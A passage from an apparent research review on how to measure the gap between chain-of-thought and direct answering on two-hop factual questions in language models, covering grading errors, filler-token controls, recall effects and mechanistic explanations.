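These numbers don't carry over directly to two-hop questions, because the models in this experiment could still write out some reasoning inside the required format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the losses to models having to produce formatted output before they have finished reasoning, and finds that accuracy recovers when they can reason freely first. A direct-answer condition deliberately makes models answer before any written reasoning, so if the paper's explanation is right, much of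 the "format" penalty is the effect a two-hop experiment is meant to measure.

The experimenter needs to remove the part of the two-hop accuracy gap between CoT and direct answering that would occur even if there were no facts to combine. Asking single-hop questions in both conditions gives an estimate of this part. If CoT raises accuracy on these by 4 points, about 4 points of the two-hop gap may have nothing to do with combining facts. The single-hop questions need to be new, because the model has already answered the component questions correctly in the selection stage, usually in the direct format.

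Kurtulush's multiple-choice questions provide a rough check on whether the terse format itself lowers scores. CoT raised scores on them by 0 to 4.6 points, compared with 54 to 68 points on mathematics, so the format by itself probably had little effect. The comparison is imperfect because some of the multiple-choice scores were already above 90% and had little room to rise.

Worked examples can make the format more familiar, but the choice of examples can bias the answers, so Yang and colleagues used none. If five of 20 examples end in the same city, for instance, the model may start guessing that city. Examples in the chain-of-thought condition also demonstrate a method, whereas direct examples can only show what an answer looks like.

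Apart from the instruction about whether to reason, the prompt should be the same in both conditions. In their tests on real facts, Balesni and colleagues asked for "a single noun phrase, without any reasoning" in one condition and a step-by-step answer in the other. In both prompts, they added that there is always an answer and told the model to give its best guess if the answer was ambiguous. If only one prompt had invited guesses, the model might have declined to answer more often in the other condition, which would have lowered its score there.

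### Grading short and long replies

A direct reply usually contains one name, so it's easy to grade. A chain of thought may mention half a dozen names, switch from one answer to another, or stop before the end. Yang and colleagues' basic scoring rule counts a reply as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it. Balesni and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each reply about real facts contained the content of the expected answer. Taken literally, both rules would accept a long reply that mentions the right answer and then rejects it.

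The table shows invented replies to the question of where Russ's spouse was born. The correct answer is Showing, and Active and Crystal are other cities.

| Condition | Reply | Correct? | "Showing" appears anywhere | First city named is Showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Showing, Active or Crystal | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Direct | Active | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| CoT | Hay was born in Showing. No, that was Knight. The answer is Active. | No | Accepted | Accepted |
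| CoT | Ha was born in Active, but Russ married Hay, who was born in Showing. | Yes | Accepted | Rejected |

Suppose a model actually gets 20 of 100 questions right directly and 80 with CoT, a gap of 60 points, and the experimenter accepts any reply that contains the right city. If 10 of the wrong direct replies are lists that include it, the direct score rises to 30% and the gap shrinks to 50 points. If instead 10 of the wrong CoT replies mention the right city along the way, the CoT score rises to 90% and the gap grows to 70 points. The same rule can therefore favor either condition, depending on how the model writes its replies. If the experimenter instead scores only the first city mentioned, and 15 of the correct CoT replies mention another city first, the gap falls to 45 points.

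Errors like this have reversed published results. An early draft of Kurtulush's study reported that CoT made models much worse at multiple-choice questions. The scoring program had taken the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, so when a model discussed the options in order, the program recorded "A" whatever the model finally chose. The apparent harm disappeared with a program that looked for the final answer.

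Another error in the same project affected the direct condition. The program that tested the models' code failed to remove a marker that separates turns in a conversation, so correct code crashed. Qwen-2.5-32B appeared to solve 15.9% of the programming problems directly, but it had actually solved 62.2%. With CoT it solved 85.4%, so the error could have widened the gap between the conditions from 23 points to almost 70.

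How often a program fails to read an answer varies widely between models and tests. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates from zero to over 90% on multiple-choice tests, and rates of 8% on one test and 47% on another for the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

In *ABCD* (2026), the main rule for extracting answers worked on over 95% of replies from most models, but on only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models. When every rule failed, the program picked an answer at random, so some unreadable replies earned points by chance. Lee and colleagues found that their program missed correct mathematics answers inside formatting marks, which exaggerated how much the formats hurt performance, and they switched to a language model as grader.

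*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes asking the model to restate its final answer in an extra step and grading only the restated answer. This makes long and short replies look alike to the grader. In the direct condition, however, the extra step could let the model reconsider, so the experimenter should check that the restated answer matches the original.

### Checks to report

Some replies will remain unreadable, and leaving them out can change the result. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded such replies from its accuracy scores. Many of them gave several contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of tokens. These problems occur mostly in long replies, so excluding the unreadable ones tends to raise the CoT score. It also leaves the two conditions with different sets of questions.

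It's better to keep every question and show how much the unreadable replies could matter. Let R be the share of all questions with a readable, correct answer and U the share with an unreadable one. The CoT gap must then lie in this range:

$$R_{\text{CoT}} - (R_{\text{direct}} + U_{\text{direct}}) \;\le\; \text{CoT gap} \;\le\; (R_{\text{CoT}} + U_{\text{CoT}}) - R_{\text{direct}}$$

If 80% of the CoT replies are correct and 10% unreadable, and 20% of the direct replies are correct and 2% unreadable, the gap in accuracy is between 58 and 70 points, depending on how many of the unreadable replies were correct. The width of that range, 12 points, is the sum of the two unreadable shares. In Kurtulush's study, excluding the programming problems, these shares were 0.90% with CoT and 0.46% without, so on average they could hardly have affected gaps of more than 50 points.

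Researchers should also publish both prompts in full, any worked examples, the token limits, and the share of replies that reached those limits. For the direct condition, they should report how long the replies were, how many named the bridge entity before the answer, and how many included reasoning. They should state whether they counted such replies as errors or excluded them, and give the score under the other rule.

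Finally, somebody should read a random sample of replies from each condition, including ones that the grader accepted. People look for mistakes when a result surprises them, as when CoT seems to make a model worse. They are much more likely to overlook a grading error that widens the gap they expected.

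## What written reasoning adds besides the intermediate answer

Written reasoning puts Hay's name into the model's input, but it also gives the model more tokens to compute with, may make the facts easier to recall, and lets the model answer in a style that its training may have favored. Only adding the name is related to joining facts. The other changes could also raise scores on questions that don't require joining facts, so experimenters can use those questions to test for them.

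### Recall of single facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. SimpleQA-Verified contains hard factual questions, about 90% of them single-hop, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. EntityQuestions uses fixed single-hop templates, such as "Who is [X] married to?" Reasoning helped all three models on both datasets.

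Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 100. They chose it to find out whether reasoning makes new answers reachable or only raises the probability of answers that were already likely. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. It also improved ordinary accuracy (k = 1), which is more relevant to two-hop experiments because they usually give the model one attempt.

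Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that call for several steps, as it should have if it helped mainly by breaking questions into steps. There were few such questions, and they differed from the others in other ways too, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference. But most of the benefit clearly came on questions with no steps to write out.

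Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same with other models. They forced three open reasoning models to start with an empty block of thinking, which lowered accuracy on two sets of trivia questions by an average of 6.9 points. The effect varied widely between models. On one of the sets, reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1%, but that of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 only from 11.8% to 12.7%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an effect measured in one model will be the same size in another.

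The small model may also have reasoned in its reply despite the empty block, since it scored 65.5% on competition mathematics with the empty block and 64.9% with normal reasoning. If it also sometimes reasoned in its replies to trivia questions, the true effect of reasoning on recall is larger than measured.

Training can also change the effect. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, and its score with reasoning rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. Training that does little to teach a model to combine facts can evidently improve its score in the chain-of-thought condition a lot.

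A model may need help to recall a fact it has learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish facts a model has stored from facts it can produce when asked. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

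The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

These percentages would be too pessimistic for most two-hop experiments, because Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions correctly. The usual single-hop check is a single question in one wording, which is also a reason to worry about it. The single-hop question "In which city was Hay born?" names Hay, while the two-hop question requires the same fact without mentioning Hay. A model could easily answer the first and fail to recall the fact for the second.

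### How much of the gap recall can explain

Here is an invented example. A model combines facts perfectly, with or without written reasoning. It recalls each fact with a probability of 0.8 when it answers directly and 0.95 with CoT, independently of the other fact. Its two-hop scores are then

$$0.8^2 = 64\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^2 \approx 90\%$$

The CoT gap is 26 points, even though nothing is wrong with the model's latent reasoning.

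Whether the single-hop checks solve this problem depends on what the 0.8 means. If the model always recalls 80% of the facts and never recalls the rest, the checks remove every question with an unavailable fact, and the model answers all the remaining questions correctly in both conditions. If it instead recalls each fact on 80% of attempts, passing a check doesn't predict success on the next attempt, and the direct score on the remaining questions is still 64%. Real models are probably somewhere in between. Researchers can estimate where by asking each single-hop question several times, as Calderon and colleagues did with eight attempts per question.

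The simplest remedy, as with an unfamiliar format, is to subtract the single-hop improvement from the two-hop improvement:

$$\text{corrected gap} = (A_2^{\text{CoT}} - A_2^{\text{direct}}) - (A_1^{\text{CoT}} - A_1^{\text{direct}})$$

where A₁ is accuracy on single-hop questions and A₂ is accuracy on two-hop questions. In the example, this gives 26 − 15 = 11 points. The right answer is zero, so the correction is too small. A two-hop question gives recall two chances to fail. If r_d is the recall rate for direct answers and r_c the rate with CoT, the gap that recall creates by itself is

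$$r_c^2 - r_d^2 = (r_c - r_d)(r_c + r_d)$$

The first factor is the single-hop improvement, 15 points. The second is 1.75 here and approaches 2 as recall becomes more reliable. If the facts are independent, the experimenter should therefore subtract almost twice the single-hop improvement.

Simple subtraction is exactly right in the opposite case, where the model always recalls either both facts or neither. The example's scores would then be 80% and 95%, a gap of 15 points. Facts about the same obscure family might behave a little like this. If the correlation between recalling one fact and recalling the other is the same in both conditions and isn't negative, the amount to subtract is between 15 and 26 points.

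Subtraction becomes harder to interpret when the model also has trouble combining facts. Let L be the share of questions on which it combines the facts directly once it has recalled both, and C the same share with CoT:

$$A_2^{\text{direct}} = r_d^2\,L \qquad A_2^{\text{CoT}} = r_c^2\,C$$

Keep the same recall rates, but let L be 20% and C 100%. The model scores 13% directly and 90% with CoT, a gap of 77 points. Subtracting the 26 points due to recall leaves 51. But if the model recalled facts as well without CoT as with it, its direct score would rise only to 18%, leaving a gap of 72 points. Recall is therefore responsible for 5 points or 26, depending on whether we imagine fixing recall or the combining of facts first. Subtraction is the cautious choice because it gives the lower estimate of how much of the gap is due to combining facts. Dividing each two-hop score by the square of its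 recall rate recovers L and C, but only if the facts are recalled independently.

The same arithmetic shows which published gaps unreliable recall could explain. GPT-4o directly answered 7.6% of the SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew. Unreliable recall alone would explain that score only if GPT-4o recalled each fact about 28% of the time, since 0.28² is about 0.08. This is hard to believe, because GPT-4o had correctly answered single-hop questions about the same facts. On questions whose intermediate answer is a country, its direct score was 84.5%. A recall rate of 92% per fact would produce that score, so unreliable recall could explain all the failures on those questions.

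These corrections use recall rates for facts asked about separately, a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose a model gives Hay's birthplace 95% of the time when the question names Hay, but only 30% of the time when it has to work out in the middle of a forward pass that Hay is the person in question. This could be classed as a failure of recall or of latent reasoning. The corrections count it as the second, which seems right for most purposes, but it means that better recall and better composition are not entirely separate. In practice, single-hop scores that are already close to 100% in both conditions also can't show that the model can only barely recall some facts.

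### Meaningless text

Experimenters replace the written reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, to measure how much of the improvement comes from the additional tokens alone. Like a longer question, filler adds positions but no layers, so it can't let the model start the second hop from the first layer with the intermediate answer already in hand, as writing "Hay" does.

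Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount an early test from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. The following year, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for it. For a while it was reasonable to assume that ordinary models did not benefit from filler.

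This is no longer true of stronger models. A count from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as the count. If filler doesn't change the models' CoT scores, it shrinks each model's two-hop CoT gap by 14 points without the model writing any reasoning steps.

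Gekhman and colleagues matched the amount of text more carefully. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on each question with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, versus 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions it was 55.4%, versus 45.7%.

With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions. Depending on the other 25, its score on the full set was between 27.2% and 29.7%, so the meaningless text produced between 60% and 85% of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to its content. They looked mainly at large values of k, where the result can differ from this one. At those values, no length of meaningless text matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer meaningless text helped up to about 2,000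 tokens and then became less useful.

The model might also work better in its thinking mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues ran a version with "Let me think." written only once. The mode and phrase were the same, but the text was much shorter, and the model did consistently worse than with the long version. On the question about Pennington, for instance, it answered 2019 with reasoning off, correctly answered 2018 with the long meaningless text, and was wrong again with the single phrase. This comparison shows that length matters, but mode may matter too, since a list of useful facts helped the model more in thinking mode than outside it.

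### Is filler really extra computation?

Filler might change how a model responds rather than how much it computes. Three hundred numbers in a row are unusual in a prompt, and they might push a model out of an unhelpful habit learned in fine-tuning. Greenblatt's results give this some support. On sums of two facts, five repeats of the question alone raised Opus 4.5's score to 84.7%, close to the 85.7% it reached with both the repeats and ten worked examples. Repeats can apparently replace worked examples, which are usually used to make a task familiar, and Greenblatt doesn't know why.

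Brauer and colleagues tested this objection on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, which is close to an ordinary two-hop question, the model is given an Indian state, such as Haryana, and must give the last letter of its capital's name. With filler after the question, DeepSeek improved from 61% to 70% and Kimi from 69% to 75%. The largest improvement was on systems of equations, where DeepSeek went from 31% to 61%. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

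Moving the filler in front of the question eliminated the improvement. A transformer reads from left to right, so it can't work on the question during filler that comes first. The result is what we would expect if filler provides room for computation. It isn't conclusive, because strange text could also affect an answer's style more when it comes right before the answer.

Their second test is more convincing. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that had the same number but a different fact. While the model was answering one question, they replaced the internal vectors stored at the dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens to 11th, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer. The dots were identical in both questions,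 so the vectors must have held information about the particular question, and the model must have used it. A change of style can't explain this result, although it could still be responsible for some of the improvement.

Brauer and colleagues could also read some of this information. When DeepSeek failed to add two facts, both facts were usually detectable at the dots but their sum was not, so these were not failures of recall. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to extend the model's ordinary single pass rather than give it a silent chain of thought, though this comparison covers only one model and one task.

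Other experiments partly support the skeptic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested filler on 13 models, using arithmetic and a task that involves counting variables in computer code. Some models gained as much as 13 points. But when one Qwen model was tested with 17 kinds of filler on multiplication problems, the kinds that hurt it most without worked examples helped it most with ten examples. A newer Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% without filler to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because the model wrote long replies instead of short answers.

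Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler from receiving any information from the text before it, and in one multiplication test the filler still improved accuracy. The model can't have used those filler positions to work on the question, so something else must have helped, such as a change in where the model directed its attention. None of these tasks involves recalling facts, so the result doesn't contradict Brauer and colleagues' result. But it does mean that a rise in accuracy with filler isn't enough to show that a model is doing extra work on the question. An experimenter should try several kinds of filler, include a version placed before the question, and check that the replies keep the required format.

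Repeating the question also adds tokens, but it is a different kind of control. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models with prompts written once and twice. Repetition significantly improved the results in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly worsened them. Padding the prompts to the same length with dots did not help.

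The proposed explanation for why repeating the prompt helps is that a model can't look ahead. When it first processes "In which city was", it has no access to the later words that show the question is about Russ. In the second copy, it can interpret every word in light of the whole question. Some of the gains were large. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%, because it had access to the question only on its second pass through the list.

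The models in this study are from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might benefit from the dots as well. But the result shows that repeats and filler shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. It also suggests that part of the CoT gap comes from reading the question a second time. When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, since written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which gives the model a second reading that it doesn't get when it answers directly.

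### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested content separately from length. They had another model extract the facts mentioned in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched off Gemini's reasoning and put the remaining facts in the prompt. Gemini did considerably better than with an equally long prompt that only repeated "There is no factual information in the context." When the filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the remaining facts still helped, though less.

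One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it had listed all ten kings. When the prompt included that list but not the statement identifying the tenth king, the model correctly answered Birendra. When the prompt included meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

A list of the first nine kings helps a lot and is close to a set of steps toward the answer. Related facts are even harder to separate from intermediate steps in two-hop questions. A model writing about Russ is likely to mention Hay, the bridge entity, and using a list that includes Hay tests much more than whether related facts make recall easier. The experimenter therefore has to remove the bridge entity as well as the answer. The list might then say where Russ grew up and what Russ does for a living.

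Related facts can also do harm if they are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's reasoning with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared different replies to the same question. Mistakes that the model makes while writing therefore lower its score in the chain-of-thought condition, so that score is not a ceiling on what the model could do with the facts it has stored.

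### The bridge entity

Yang and colleagues think writing the bridge entity is the main reason CoT works so much better than direct answering. To test whether the instruction alone would help, they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "Think step-by-step, but do it only internally" and told it which intermediate fact to find, such as the person's birth year. It answered 6.1% of the SOCRATES questions correctly, compared with 8.4% under the ordinary direct instruction.

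This is good evidence that the model didn't fail because it missed the question's structure or because it hadn't been asked to reason. It is weaker evidence against the other explanations. The longer instruction added only a few tokens, far fewer than the filler that helped Gemini 3 Pro. The model also still had to reply with only the answer, so any problem with that format remained. The drop from 8.4% to 6.1% probably doesn't show that the instruction did harm, since the set of usable questions depends on how the model replies.

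Yang and colleagues also looked at the questions Claude got wrong with CoT. In 96.0% of these failures, it had written the wrong bridge entity. They conclude that the bridge entity plays a crucial role, because Claude rarely went wrong once it had written the right one. I expect this is true, but a percentage of failures can't establish it alone. We would also need to know how often Claude succeeded after writing the right entity and how often after writing a wrong one.

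The scores on SOCRATES include only questions for which the model had already given the right bridge entity when asked for it separately. So in almost all of its CoT failures, Claude failed to reproduce a fact that it had produced before. One correct answer to a single-hop question doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the fact later, even with no limit on how much it can write.

### A ladder of controls

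An experimenter can separate these ingredients by adding conditions between the direct answer and the full chain of thought. Each condition places extra text after the question and still requires the model to answer immediately. The scores in the last column are invented.

| Condition | Text before the answer | What the difference from the row above isolates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | | 20% |
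| Filler | A count from 1 to 300 | More tokens to compute with, plus any effect of strange text on the model's behavior | 26% |
| Repeats | The question again, several times | A second reading of the question | 30% |
| Unrelated text | True sentences about other people | The loss of that second reading, and any effect of ordinary prose | 25% |
| Related facts | Facts about Russ that mention neither Hay nor Showing | Easier recall because of related content | 33% |
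| Bridge entity supplied | "Russ is married to Hay." | Having the first fact, with Hay's name in the text | 82% |
| Full CoT | The model's own reasoning | Help with the second fact, minus the cost of the model's own mistakes | 88% |

The inserted texts should be equally long, so the sentence about Hay needs padding. Otherwise, the conditions also differ in the amount of computation. For hybrid models, it's worth adding a condition with one short phrase in the thinking block, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to separate the effect of thinking mode from the effect of the filler.

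In this invented case, supplying the bridge entity in the prompt accounts for 49 of the 68 points between direct answering and full CoT. The added sentence both puts Hay's name into the text and gives the model a fact it might not have recalled. Restricting the test to questions where the model correctly names the bridge entity, here Russ's spouse, in each of several attempts would remove most of the effect of supplying a missing fact.

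The last step can be negative because a model that writes its own bridge entity sometimes gets it wrong, as Claude did, while a supplied one is always right. The sizes of the other steps depend on their order, because two kinds of help may fix the same failures. If filler and related facts each fix the same 5% of failures, that gain appears at whichever comes first in the ladder.

If running all seven conditions is too much and there is room for only one more, supplying the bridge entity is probably the best choice, because it shows whether the model can complete the second hop in the same terse format. If the model still fails when given Hay's name, the direct failures may have little to do with finding the bridge entity silently, and the experimenter should recheck the format and how reliably the model recalls the second fact.

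## Competing explanations of the gap

Suppose that a model fails the question about Russ's spouse when it must answer at once, but gets it right as soon as the prompt adds "Russ is married to Hay." It can evidently get from the name Hay to the city of Showing. What it can't do is get there from whatever it has silently worked out about Russ's spouse. At least three things could be going wrong inside the network:

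| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Layer order | The model identifies Hay only after the layers that hold Hay's birthplace | Storing the birthplace in later layers, or running the early layers again |
| Representation mismatch | The vector for Hay that the first lookup produces can't start a second lookup | Training that makes this vector resemble the one for the written name |
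| Missing second copy | The model learned Hay's birthplace only for questions that name Hay | Training on the birthplace as a second hop |

All three explanations predict the same scores. Writing "Hay" removes all three problems at once, so the CoT gap can't show which one the model had. To tell them apart, researchers have to change how a model stores its facts or examine its internal vectors while it answers.

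### Layer order

If layer order were the only problem, models should do much better on the invented chains, where their accuracy in answering directly was at chance. Balesni and colleagues point out that if training put each fact at a random layer, the first fact would come before the second in half of all chains, so a model should answer about 50% of two-hop questions directly. They call this a lower bound because a model may store a fact more than once. With two independently placed copies of each fact, the order is wrong only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. This happens one time in six, so accuracy should be about 83%.

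This argument assumes that facts are placed randomly across layers, but they may well cluster. If nearly all lookups happen in the same few layers, the first result will almost always arrive too late for the second lookup, so layer order alone would predict accuracy near zero.

Balesni and colleagues therefore tried to make Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts. They trained only layers 0–12 on the first facts (Russ is married to Hay), then only layers 12–24 on the second facts (Hay was born in Showing), and finally all layers on the practice two-hop questions. They ran this cycle twice. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

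This is fairly good evidence that the right order isn't enough. But training in stages also lowered the single-hop and CoT scores, which weakens the evidence because it suggests that the model recalled the facts less reliably. The last stage could also have moved some facts to other layers.

The best evidence for layer order comes from real facts. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out when a model identifies the bridge entity. They took the vector at the word "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt, in place of a word the model was about to describe. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector must have contained information about him. Repeating this for every layer shows the first layer at which Lennon is readable.

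In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the two-hop question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but failed, as the layer-order explanation predicts. But the delay was smaller as a share of total layers in the other five models, and in two of them the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

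Biran and colleagues also tried a repair they call back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and let the model continue from there, so it could use the early layers a second time. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word.

These percentages are easy to overrate, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each patch independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of the questions would count as repaired. Luck probably doesn't explain every repair, since the successful pairs clustered in particular layers. For example, when Biran and colleagues patched the last word in LLaMA 2 13B, moving a vector from a late layer to an early one worked best. A useful baseline would be how often at least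 one patch produces a specific wrong answer, such as the spouse of a different musician.

The layer-order explanation depends on models working through a question hop by hop, which they may not always do. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the head entity only at layer 5.6. A model that strictly followed the chain couldn't have the answer before the first intermediate step.

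Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition. It may often be a guess from the question's wording, because their set of correctly answered questions includes any that the model could guess that way. The early recall also seems to matter less in Llama 3 8B, the better of their two models. Damaging the early vectors at the end of the question lowered the older GPT-J's confidence in the right answer more than damaging those at the head entity did, but the reverse was true for Llama 3 8B.

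The result is only weak evidence against layer order as an explanation of two-hop failures, because Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, and GPT-J's averages for four hops don't show the answer coming before the first bridge entity. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that answered a long question correctly did so by following the chain.

### The bridge entity as output and as input

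Forcing the facts into the right order may have failed because the training did not require the lower layers to produce similar vectors for "Hay" and "Russ's spouse". When Llama learned Hay's birthplace in layers 12–24, those layers received the vector for the written word "Hay", but in the two-hop question they receive the vector for "Russ's spouse".

Balesni and colleagues suspect the main difficulty is that a vector good for producing a name may be useless for looking up facts about the name's owner. From "Russ is married to Hay", a model learns to produce a vector that makes "Hay" the likely next word. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to look up the birthplace starting from the word "Hay" itself.

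To encourage the models to form a usable vector for the bridge entity, Balesni and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the text, and c sets the weight of the second. The second term applied at layer 10, at the last word describing the bridge entity. One version trained the vector there to predict the name "Hay" when passed through the model's final output step, a way of reading vectors known as the logit lens. The other trained it to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay". Neither version improved direct answers.

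The form of the vector may still matter. The added loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions, so the model had memorized the bridge entities it practiced on and had not learned to find new ones. The experiment therefore didn't show whether a model that has the right vector for Hay can then find the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues also note that their added loss trained only the first hop and did not train later layers to use the result.

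Back-patching suggests that any mismatch is at most partial in models with ordinary pretraining. If an early layer can use a vector from a late layer to find the right answer, the vector works as an input even though it didn't come from a written name.

In September 2025, Lin, Chen and Xu released *Identity Bridge*, which proposes a much simpler remedy. They trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and added examples in which the bridge entity is both the question and the answer, as if the model had to reply "Hay" to "Hay". When there was only one type of first relation and one type of second relation, the models answered nearly all two-hop questions, although they had never seen one in training. Without the added examples, they failed completely. Lin, Chen and Xu wrote that the method "resolves" the compositionality gap.

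Lin and colleagues have since revised the paper as *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, and now call the result a shortcut. Their reason is that a far simpler model, which can't take two steps, succeeds in the same way. This model has a table W of scores that each input word gives to each possible answer, and it just adds them up:

$$\text{score}(\text{Showing}) = W_{\text{Russ},\,\text{Showing}} + W_{\text{spouse},\,\text{Showing}} + W_{\text{birthplace},\,\text{Showing}}$$

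The word "birthplace" favors all cities about equally, and "spouse" doesn't favor any particular city. The model can therefore rank Showing above other cities only if Russ's own row in the table favors Showing, even though no training example mentions both Russ and Showing.

The preference arises because gradient descent tends toward tables that reuse a few patterns. The added examples require Hay's row to favor "Hay", and the birthplace fact requires it to favor "Showing". Russ's row must also favor "Hay", so the simplest solution is to reuse Hay's whole pattern, including "Showing". Without the added examples, the two rows have nothing in common. Lin and colleagues prove that for this simple model, the right answer wins on every two-hop question with the added examples and loses without them.

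This kind of solution should break down when Russ has a boss and a teacher as well as a spouse. Russ's row will then favor all three birthplaces, and adding up separate scores can't show which one the question is about. Accuracy did fall steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations from one to nine, in the simple model, GPT-2 and three newer designs. Smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights slowed the decline in GPT-2. They also brought its vectors for "Russ's spouse" closer to those for "Hay", which looks more like a real repair of the mismatch.

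The shortcut makes success with invented facts harder to interpret. A model that names the right city must have used both facts, but it may have combined them during training rather than while answering. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in pretrained models too. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models gave the right city a higher probability even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The increase was largest for questions the models had learned to answer. The same shortcut may partly explain the successes with Kevin and Python. The deletion test would discard such items as memorized, even though the model had never read the answer next to the head entity.

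The identity examples also can't be the whole remedy. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides something similar, because pretrained models can repeat a name, but Llama 3 can surely repeat "Hay" and still failed. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary for two-hop answers in a simplified setting. The proof evidently doesn't extend to training on two-hop questions, because other small models have learned to join facts that way without identity examples.

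### Learning each fact twice

According to the rule from Johnston and colleagues, a standard transformer needs separate copies of a fact for the first and second hop. Earlier research had found that transformers hold up to about two bits of factual information per parameter, so a model that has to learn every fact twice should reach that limit sooner.

In a world of 1,000 people, naming one of them takes about 10 bits. Each person in the experiment had 17 relations to other people, such as a boss or a best friend. Leaving out some smaller terms, the storage needed per person is then:

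| Method | Bits per person |
|---|---|
| One copy of each fact | 17 × 10 = 170 |
| Two copies of each fact | 2 × 17 × 10 = 340 |
| Every two-hop answer memorized separately | 17 × 17 × 10 = 2,890 |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and compared how much the models learned with these predictions. Without CoT, the results best matched the prediction for models that store two copies of each fact. With CoT, the models learned more than would be possible if they needed two copies, and came close to the prediction for one. This supports the idea that written reasoning lets a model use the same stored fact in either position.

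The measurement is rough. Johnston and colleagues found a capacity of only about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts in their main runs, and deeper models gave less consistent results. But how the models handled new questions points to the same conclusion.

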